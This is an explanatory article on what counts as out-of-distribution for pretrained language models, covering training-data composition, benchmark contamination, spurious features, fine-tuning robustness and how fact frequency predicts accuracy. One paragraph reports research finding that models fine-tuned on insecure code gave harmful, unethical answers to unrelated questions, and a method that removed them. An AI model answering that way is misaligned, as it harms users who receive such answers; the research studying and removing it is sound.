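# What counts as out-of-distribution for a pretrained language model: rare events, human biases, and the inductive biases of pretraining and prompting

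## What distribution shift means when the training set is most of the web

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a machine-learning model learned from and the one on which people use or evaluate it. A distribution assigns a probability to each possible example. An input or task is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlikely under a specified training distribution. We have to specify which one because a language model is trained in several rounds on different text, and an input that is common in one round can be rare in another.

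Distribution shift is usually easy to identify for a small model. If engineers train a classifier on film reviews and then run it on book reviews, the book reviews are clearly new. A modern language model has learned from both, so it is much harder to say what would be new to it.

### Where the training distribution comes from

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is called a base model. Developers of most commercial systems keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published both the weights and the training data of its model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, most of them web pages. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the tokens, code about 7%,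 and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of instructions and good responses. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens after pretraining, less than 1% of the pretraining total. Users can also adapt a model without changing its weights by putting instructions or solved examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each solved example a demonstration. Many recent models also generate "thinking", text used to work on the problem before the answer begins.

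"Most of the web" describes the training set only loosely. The Olmo developers started from 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters for spam, adult content, bad formatting and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers then sampled unevenly from these, giving science and software more weight than they have online. One setting they illustrate discards the bottom 40% of pages by estimated quality and repeats the top 5% seven times. Spanish pages are common on the web but rare in this corpus, because the language filter kept only documents with English text.

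Even a very large corpus doesn't determine how a model will treat every new case. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives the example of a set of film reviews in which every favourable review ends with an exclamation mark and no unfavourable one does. Two rules fit the data perfectly: call a review positive if it recommends the film, or call it positive if it ends with "!". The rules give different answers for "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", and nothing in the training set favours either rule. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization when both fit the data. The exclamation mark is a spurious feature, which means that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't enough to determine it.

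### Shift in the inputs and shift in the answers

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. The probability of meeting the pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each input occurs, and the second, p(y|x), is how likely each answer is given the input. Either can change without the other. Moving from film reviews to book reviews changes p(x) but not p(y|x), because a sentence of praise is still positive. The taxonomy *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) illustrates a change in p(y|x) with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review.

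The symbols are less ambiguous than the names. Most writers call a change in p(x) alone "covariate shift", but they disagree about what to call a change in p(y|x). The 2022 taxonomy calls it "label shift". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls it "concept shift" and uses "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is overall. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift", which also covers the arrival of new categories, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

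The split between p(x) and p(y|x) is even less clear for language models. During pretraining, x is the text so far and y is the next token. The probability of a document is the product of these next-token probabilities, so changing which documents exist usually changes both p(x) and p(y|x). The split becomes useful again when x is a complete question and y is a complete answer. It also explains part of what a prompt does. For example, "it doesn't run" is praise for a mascara but a complaint about a car, so the same input can have conflicting labels. Adding "Review of a mascara:" before the phrase gives the two cases different inputs, which turns the conflict in p(y|x) into a difference in p(x). The model can handle that difference if its training text included both kinds of review.

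A second distinction is whether the new inputs fall within the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs it could reasonably produce. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024), which examines which failures pretraining can fix, illustrates the two cases with photographs. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the model is later given mostly outdoor cats and indoor dogs, the shift is in-support, because the frequencies have changed but the training set already included every kind of picture. If all the training photographs were taken in daytime and the model is later given night scenes, the shift is out-of-support.

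Training data alone can't guarantee correct answers on inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Zhao proves this by considering two worlds that have opposite answers in a region of inputs the training distribution never produces, and agree everywhere else. Both worlds generate identical training data, so a learner ends up with the same model in each and must be wrong in at least one of them. Success in that region depends on an assumption that links it to the inputs the training distribution covers, or on an inductive bias that happens to suit it.

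The support of a text distribution has no sharp boundary. Almost any string of words has some probability of appearing on a web page, so whether the distribution "could reasonably produce" a string depends heavily on what counts as reasonable, and novelty becomes a matter of degree.

### Why testing on another dataset stops working

Researchers traditionally studied distribution shift by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. This works when they know everything the model has learned from. A pretrained model's corpus may already include the second dataset, or data very similar to it.

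Outsiders usually cannot check whether a test differs from a model's training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how far its training data overlap with the tests it publishes results on. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index changed its criteria and added companies in between. The 2022 taxonomy uses the term "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers assume that the test differs from the training data without checking. Even invented words, which psychologists use to test whether children can form plurals, are less reliable as a test when the words may be in the corpus along with the paper that introduced them.

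Open training data help less than one would hope. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test item but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The standard filters compare strings of characters or words, and no single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

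Counts of the form "at least one match among the hundred nearest" are sensitive to error. The team's first automated judge wrongly labeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates, so a stronger model rechecked its positives. The first judge also missed a fair share of real duplicates, and the search covered only a small fraction of the pretraining text, so the totals could well be too low. Some of this overlap occurs because the exercises are common. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any corpus with enough Python will contain.

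The overlap still affects scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 training items in 10,000 are semantic duplicates. When they fine-tuned models on data with that proportion of reworded items from MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR items whose duplicates they had left out of the training data. In their wider experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. A model can therefore do well on test questions that are absent from its corpus because it has trained on similar questions from the same benchmark, and its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a real shift. They write that no one has yet tried a strict and verified separation of training from test data with large language models.

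One way to be sure that an input is new to a model is to train the model on a restricted dataset whose contents are known. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typing errors. A typo is almost certainly new to that model, but not to Llama 3.1 8B, whose web-scale pretraining data is full of them. Yet when the same team misspelled 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, which generates thinking before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo. Suresh and colleagues call these inputs out-of-distribution. Typos and exam questions are almost certainly both in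 the pretraining text, so the label more plausibly means that exam questions with typos are uncommon there.

### He He's questions and four senses of shift

In a talk in London on 4 November 2022, the NLP researcher He He dealt mostly with spurious features in fine-tuned classifiers and concluded that pretraining and scale had so far consistently made models more robust. She then asked what is out-of-distribution with respect to the pretraining data, a question the older experiments could not answer. On her last slide, she listed two candidates, "rare events, human biases". She also asked what the inductive bias of language-model pretraining is, and how prompting or in-context learning works.

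Her two candidates are different kinds of shift, and two other cases should also be treated separately. The table lists these four senses in which a pretrained model can face a shift.

| Sense of shift | Example | What differs from the training text | Would more text of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare or absent content | A fact that one document in a billion states | p(x) is tiny or zero | Yes, if it includes the content |
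| Rare combinations or tasks | An exam question with misspelled words | The parts are common, the whole is not | Somewhat |
| Text that departs from the truth or from a fair standard | A false belief that most documents repeat | p(y\|x) in the text differs from the p(y\|x) people want | No |
| Text written later | A change of office-holder after the corpus closed | p(x), p(y\|x) or both | No, only newer text |

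Rare content matters because it makes up a large share of text, even though each fact, event or task in it seldom appears. Researchers call this content the long tail, and a user's question has a good chance of involving it.

The number of possible combinations of attributes grows faster than any corpus can. If we describe people by just three attributes, with a thousand occupations, a thousand towns and a thousand hobbies, there are a billion combinations, about a quarter of the number of documents in Olmo 3's mix. Whether a model handles an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts well depends heavily on its inductive bias, which is one reason He's questions belong together.

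"Human bias" in data means a systematic gap between what people write and what is true, how often things happen, or how people ought to be judged. Identifying the last kind of gap requires a standard from outside the text. One example of this kind from He's talk is that systems for working out whom a pronoun refers to rely on an association between gender and occupation. That association may accurately summarize the training text and still be the wrong basis for deciding who "she" is in a given sentence.

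The sources in a training set can end at different dates, so a single "knowledge cutoff" can mislead. Olmo 3's web crawl runs to 31 December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023 and its arXiv papers in April 2023. A Wikipedia article written in 2024 is therefore newer than the model's copy of Wikipedia, even though a blog post from the same week falls within the dates of the web crawl.

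### A false belief in ninety documents out of a hundred

Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus answer a certain question, and 90 of them repeat the same false belief while 10 give the truth. Let q be the probability that a model gives to the false answer. Pretraining minimizes the average of the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever the text actually contains, which here is

L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

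Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), so q = 0.9. The best possible next-token predictor gives the falsehood a probability of 0.9, and its loss is about 0.33. A model that instead gave the truth a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 2.08, more than six times as high. Pretraining therefore favors the less truthful model. If the software always picks the most likely answer, as it often does, users get the falsehood every time.

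This question is common, and the model has fitted its training distribution exactly, but its answer still fails the person who asked. The shift is in p(y|x), which differs between the training text and the target. A human bias of this sort can be strongest where training data are most plentiful.

A fact that appears once in a billion documents would appear about four times in Olmo 3's mix of 3.87 billion. If all four documents are right, the text agrees with the target, and the best predictor is right too. A model may still fail to learn the fact from so few documents, since accuracy on such facts tends to rise with the number of documents that state them. Ten times as much text of the same kind would contain about forty such documents and probably fix the problem. For the false belief, the same increase would give 900 documents against 100, and the best predictor would still assign it a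 probability of 0.9.

Curation and prompting can both lower the false answer's 0.9 probability by changing the relevant distribution. If the 10 truthful documents were all high quality and the developers included each one seven times, the false answer's share would drop to 90 out of 160, or 56%. Now suppose instead that 12 of the original 100 documents are written in the style of an encyclopedia and 9 of those 12 are correct. A prompt in that style makes the correct answer the more likely continuation, at 75%, without changing the model. Fine-tuning on corrected answers can shift the balance again, so the 0.9 figure describes a base model given a plain question.

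A detector of strange inputs would not catch this failure. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divided unfamiliar text into two types. Background shift changes features that do not affect the label, as when a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews receives GoodReads book reviews. Semantic shift introduces something the labels do not cover, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. Across 14 pairs of datasets, detectors that flag text to which a language model gives low probability did better on background shift, while detectors that flag text when the classifier has low confidence in its own label did better on semantic shift. Neither kind reliably caught "challenge" examples, which researchers write to break a model's shortcuts, and Arora and colleagues concluded that these must be a different type of OOD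 data. Both kinds of detector would also miss the question with 90 false answers, because its wording is ordinary and the model is 90% confident.

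## Fine-tuning a pretrained model and testing it on shifted data

The oldest evidence on how pretrained language models handle distribution shift comes from fine-tuning a model on one labeled dataset and testing it on a different one for the same task. Much of this work was done before 2023, when fine-tuning was the usual way to get a model to do a task.

### Changes of topic and style

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran such tests on seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, comparing older models with BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained to fill in hidden words in text. A BERT model fine-tuned on sentence pairs from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on new telephone pairs, 82.3% on pairs from letters and 80.8% on pairs from face-to-face conversations. On another task, rating how similar two sentences are, the score of an older network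 called an LSTM fell by over 35% when the source of the sentences changed, while RoBERTa's rose slightly.

The reason for the difference was unclear. The performance gap between familiar and shifted data was no smaller for larger versions of BERT. RoBERTa, which was trained on more text, was more robust than the large BERT, but the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens, while one set of word vectors used in the weaker models was trained on about 840 billion.

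Some of these shifts were also mild. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity of dataset pairs commonly used in such tests and found that two sets of film reviews were among the most alike. When they fine-tuned the pretrained model T5 on Amazon product reviews, it scored higher on IMDb film reviews (92.7%) than on new Amazon reviews (90.9%). It scored only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a set of sentences that researchers chose or wrote to be hard for sentiment models.

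### Training examples that contradict a shortcut

Other tests target a particular spurious feature. Many of them use natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the standard datasets, and their habits left clues to the answers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a small classifier that scored 61.6% on one of these datasets, SNLI, when given only the hypotheses. It scored 89.4% when given the premises too, and guessing would score 33.3%.

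Word overlap is another clue. In MNLI, an NLI dataset with about 393,000 training pairs, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from the premise. The test set HANS includes many pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists." QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, has a similar shortcut. Two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. This shortcut fails on pairs in the test set PAWS such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

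In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on MNLI and QQP and measured their accuracy on all four sets.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
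| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS from chance to as much as 77.1%, but it made almost no difference on PAWS.

Tu and colleagues traced the gain on HANS to a small part of MNLI. In 727 of its training pairs, about 0.2%, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. They deleted non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect.

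That deletion removed about 25,000 pairs, including many with only partial overlap. A smaller deletion on the paraphrase task gives clearer evidence. A BERT model fine-tuned on QQP together with three other datasets scored 45.9% on PAWS. Removing just 228 non-paraphrases with complete overlap from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it to 44.3%. Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining does not let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data, but does help it learn from a few examples of them.

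The number of examples a model needs depends on the pattern. Models fine-tuned directly on 11,990 HANS examples quickly reached 100% accuracy. Models fine-tuned on the same number of PAWS examples, which are longer and grammatically more complex, struggled to reach 90%. Rare patterns also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth.

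### Irrelevant and necessary spurious features

Whether a model should ignore a spurious feature depends on what the feature does. In her 2022 talk, He gave an example of each of two kinds:

- **Irrelevant:** "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" and "Zhang's new film is brilliant" are both positive. The director's name may go with good reviews in the training data, but changing it should not change the answer.
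- **Necessary:** "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", but "I don't love cats" does not. The word "don't" is not enough to show a contradiction, but the first example would not be one without it.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define these kinds with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example would change the right answer. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither the feature nor a given answer would make that answer right. Every spurious feature has a low probability of sufficiency, but the probability of necessity is low for irrelevant features and high for necessary ones. Negation and word overlap are necessary features, and Joshi and colleagues argue that this kind is common in language tasks.

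Necessary features are harder to test than irrelevant ones. Researchers can test an irrelevant feature, such as the director's name, by changing it and checking that the prediction stays the same. To test a necessary feature, they have to keep it and change something else, which may introduce another difficulty. HANS, for example, keeps word overlap high, but many of its pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive or sentences beginning with "Probably". RoBERTa large correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI's own evaluation data. A low score on HANS therefore reflects both reliance on overlap and trouble understanding grammar that was rare in fine-tuning.

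Balancing the data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa large only on high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each answer, so that overlap didn't predict the answer. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, which often require different knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. When they did the same with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, the model did about equally well with and without it.

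### What pretraining can fix in image classifiers

Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for a general account of which failures pretraining can fix. They first needed a fair measure, because a more accurate model usually does better on shifted data as well. They train a set of models from scratch, without pretraining, and fit a line that predicts each model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the original data. (They rescale the accuracies first, which makes the relationship closer to a straight line.) The effective robustness of a model M is then

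ER(M) = actual shifted accuracy of M − shifted accuracy the line predicts for M

Suppose models trained from scratch with 80% accuracy on the original data typically get 60% on the shifted data. A pretrained model that gets 80% on the original data and 67% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 7 percentage points.

Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each input feature. Let x be a list of features, y a label of +1 or −1, and w the weights. Training minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) over the training examples. Assume that this sum has a minimum and that the training inputs all lie in a subspace W, which has fewer dimensions than the full space of possible inputs. Gradient descent with a suitable step size, starting from weights w_init, then ends at

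w_final = w\* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

where w\* depends only on the training data. The reason is that each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights. All those inputs lie in W, so no step can change the part of the weights perpendicular to W. Inside W the loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any start.

For example, suppose one feature measures darkness and equals zero in every training photograph. Its weight never changes during training. The weight has no effect on daytime photographs, but it matters for photographs taken at night, where a good value from pretraining could help. However, if indoor backgrounds are correlated with cats in the training data, the data determine the weight on backgrounds, and pretraining can't change its final value.

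Deep networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They made two in-support shifts, which changed only how often familiar things occurred or went together. In one, half of the training images had a tint that matched their class, while the test images had random tints. In the other, classes that were common in training were rare in testing, and vice versa. They also made two out-of-support shifts, one by tinting only the test images and the other by turning them upside down. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to the in-support shifts and a substantial amount to the out-of-support ones.

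Natural shifts gave a similar but less clear result. The team compared 55 pretrained models with models trained from scratch, testing them on three datasets: sketches, other artistic renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet. A separate classifier split each dataset into images that looked like ImageNet images and images that did not (out-of-support). For the sketches and renditions, pretraining helped much more on the out-of-support images, though only 162 of about 51,000 sketches fell in the other group. On ImageNet-V2 it helped little with either group, although the classifier marked 8,080 of the 10,000 images as out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images are mostly harder and require little extrapolation.

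Cohen-Wang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) summarize their findings as a rule of thumb that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias. If so, a small unbiased fine-tuning set may be better than a large biased one, because pretraining can make up for the small set's lack of variety. They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model that learns to recognize blond hair from these photographs can use gender as a shortcut.

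The team took photographs of women and edited each one to switch the hair between blond and not blond. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 64 images, including both originals and edits. This model was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, as measured by accuracy on the group each model handled worst, such as blond men. The robustness extended to men even though the 64 images showed only women. Models trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy.

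Pretraining can also introduce a bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset without that class.

### Applying the rule to language

These experiments all used images, so applying the rule to language models is an inference. Some language results fit it well. BERT handled new genres of text, and pretraining barely helped on PAWS, where the failure comes from a bias in QQP.

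HANS fits the rule less easily, because MNLI contains some HANS-like pairs, which makes the shift at least partly in-support, but pretraining still helped a lot. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare this with an exception in their own experiments, where pretraining provided some robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. They suggest that examples without the matching tint were so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pretrained models extrapolated better from those few examples. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the rule harder to test, because nobody has said how rare the examples have to be.

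The deletion experiment raises the opposite problem. Removing the counterexamples should put HANS further outside the support of the fine-tuning data, where pretraining can help, but accuracy fell to chance. This doesn't contradict the rule, which is only that pretraining *can* help with extrapolation. The theorem suggests one reason it might not. A HANS pair combines unfamiliar grammar with high word overlap, which MNLI covers thoroughly. Fine-tuning sets a strong weight on overlap, and whatever the model learned about grammar from pretraining would have to outweigh it.

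Effective robustness may also be harder to measure for language, since it relies on a straight-line relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of T5 models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested them on ANLI, an NLI set that people wrote to fool models. As accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose. They suggest that the models first learned shortcuts such as word overlap and only later learned the real task.

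Using a larger model does not make biased fine-tuning data safe. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. Accuracy was often, but not always, lower at 90%. It dropped sharply when the pattern made "no answer" the preferred reply to questions about a document. When the pattern put correct answers to math problems between 1 and 5, accuracy dropped modestly at most, and some models improved. The experiment included no models trained from scratch, so it can't show how much pretraining helped.

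Biased fine-tuning can also affect behavior on unrelated tasks. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses a 2025 finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The paper treats this as shortcut learning, in which the model learns a broad trait that happens to correlate with the narrow task. Its method for removing such traits eliminated the misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter coding model while preserving 98% of the model's performance on the task.

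### Differences the model cannot observe

Training and test data can also differ in ways that are not in the text itself, as Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. In one experiment, they train a model to predict how positive a sentence will seem to readers. The writers of the training sentences meant to sound positive, and the writers of the test sentences did not. The writer's intention affects the result, but the model receives only the words. A model can also miss a difference that is in the text if its internal representation omits it.

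The standard way to estimate performance on a new distribution is to reweight the old examples. If a kind of text is twice as common in the new distribution, it counts twice. This corrects only for differences the model can observe. Lin and colleagues therefore add a margin for the others:

worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting the loss from what the model observes, and ν, which reflects how uneven the reweighting is. The other three terms describe the hidden variables. C_Y is how much they would help predict the loss, C_D is how much they would help tell the two distributions apart, and ρ is how closely these two effects are related. The formula assumes that any text in the new distribution could also have come from the old one, so it does not apply to out-of-support shifts.

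The team tried this on GPT-4.1, moving from MATH, a set of competition problems that were probably in the model's training data, to altered versions of the same problems. The standard estimate was too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed a problem's logic rather than only surface details such as the numbers. The margin can close the gap, but the team needed the true scores to find the required size. Without labeled examples from the new distribution, users have to guess the strength of the hidden variables, and in the team's training experiments, guessing too high made models worse.

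### One shifted test does not predict another

A model's accuracy on one shifted dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, on NLI data and tested each one on seven other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. After fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI, 76.8% on a set of science questions called SciTail and 49.7% on PAWS. The largest OLMo 2 model did about as well on MNLI (84.1%), but worse on SciTail (60.7%) and better on PAWS (69.6%).

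The team also checked whether scores on different shifted sets rise and fall together during fine-tuning. Because a generally better model tends to improve everywhere, they removed the part of each score that accuracy on the original task could predict, then correlated the remainders. For some pairs of test sets, the correlation was positive in one model and negative in another. They found no consistent pattern across model sizes or training sets. Describing a model as "robust to distribution shift" based on one test is therefore risky. The experiments covered only NLI and small fine-tuning sets, so results could differ on other tasks or with more fine-tuning data.

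### New to the fine-tuning set, but perhaps not to the model

In all these fine-tuning tests, "out-of-distribution" means unlikely under the fine-tuning distribution, not the pretraining one. HANS uses passive sentences that are rare in MNLI, but any large collection of English has millions of them. Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the test sets themselves were in their models' pretraining data.

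Skipping fine-tuning changes the results considerably. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few Amazon reviews as demonstrations, it scored 87.8% on new Amazon reviews, slightly below the fine-tuned T5 model's 90.9%. On DynaSent it scored 77.2%, while T5 scored 47.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is larger and may have been a better model, or its training data may have included DynaSent. It also had not been fine-tuned on 30,000 Amazon reviews, as T5 had, so it had not learned to rely on their peculiarities.

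Models can do suspiciously well on a familiar benchmark for reasons other than prior exposure. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports tests in which researchers deleted the nouns from NLI questions, which should make many of them impossible to answer. Models that answered without thinking first kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Signs of exposure to the test items did not predict which models kept more of their performance. The researchers then wrote 368 new items that no model could have encountered. All eight language models they tested kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its telltale cues.

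A fine-tuning test can show how a model responds to bias or gaps in a dataset whose contents are known, but it can't establish what is new relative to pretraining. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it was unclear which of their test sets were out-of-distribution for large language models. They considered only shifts over time confirmed, and testing those requires data released after a model's pretraining text was collected.

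## Counting how often a fact appears in the training text

When a pretraining corpus is public, researchers can count how often something appears in it instead of guessing what would be new to the model. These counts are the most direct evidence on rare events, the first of He's two candidates. Most of this work is about facts involving named people, places and things, because names are relatively easy to find in text.

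### Linking entities and counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to a question. A text can state a fact in many ways, so searching for one sentence would miss most of them. They looked instead for documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count took four steps:

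1. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, on five corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.
3. They ran the same program on each test question together with its accepted answers. The most common entity among the answers became the answer entity. If the question named several entities, they chose the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity.
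4. They counted the documents that appear on both lists and called these the "relevant documents".

They discarded questions with a count of zero because a zero was probably a linking error, so the study covers rare facts but not facts absent from the training text.

A document can mention both names without stating the fact. To see how often this happens, the team read one randomly chosen relevant document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful but not enough. The method's precision is therefore 33% if only the first group counts as correct, and about 60% if both do. A question with 10 documents counted as relevant may have only three or four that state its answer.

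### Accuracy rises with the count

The team tested models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They gave each model four demonstrations and had it answer from memory. The largest was BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. Smaller models showed the same trend with lower accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

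The number of documents that mention the subject, or the number that mention the answer, also predicts accuracy overall. But neither count predicts accuracy on questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, so frequent mentions of the subject help little if the corpus rarely connects it with the answer.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure things are simply harder, using Natural Questions items that five people had answered. They scored each person against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend. These people had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, so the comparison tested their reading rather than their memory. It still shows that the rare questions were not confusing or badly written.

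### Deleting the documents and retraining

To test whether more relevant documents cause higher accuracy, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered crawl of the web. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents for those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, where both models did poorly.

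The deletion removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained on less text. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the models only on the questions whose documents were deleted. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the corpus, would have shown how much of the drop came from the smaller corpus alone.

Later experiments support a causal link but also find exceptions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text in which software had replaced names with placeholders. The software missed 10–13% of the names, but the models' accuracy at answering questions from memory was still close to random at every model size. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that models sometimes recall facts whose two entities never appear together in the matched training text. The 2025 researchers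 attributed this to good guesses about likely answers and to related facts.

Frequency also doesn't determine when a model learns a fact or whether it later forgets it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model with about a billion parameters through pretraining, using more accurate counts of entity mentions. In a typical stretch of training, the model learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times in that stretch and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

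### How large a model would need to be

One way to improve accuracy on rare facts is to train a larger model. Kandpal and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters (R² = 0.98 for a straight-line fit). Extrapolating from this trend, they estimate in the introduction that a model would need about a quadrillion (10^15) parameters for competitive accuracy on rare questions. In their detailed analysis, they estimate that matching people, or a strong system trained for the task, would take over a quintillion (10^18). These sizes are roughly 5,700 and 5.7 million times that of BLOOM-176B.

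Using about five times as much data usually brought only small gains. Mixing in other sources was unlikely to help much either, because the five corpora covered the same facts. Document counts in any two of them had a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.97.

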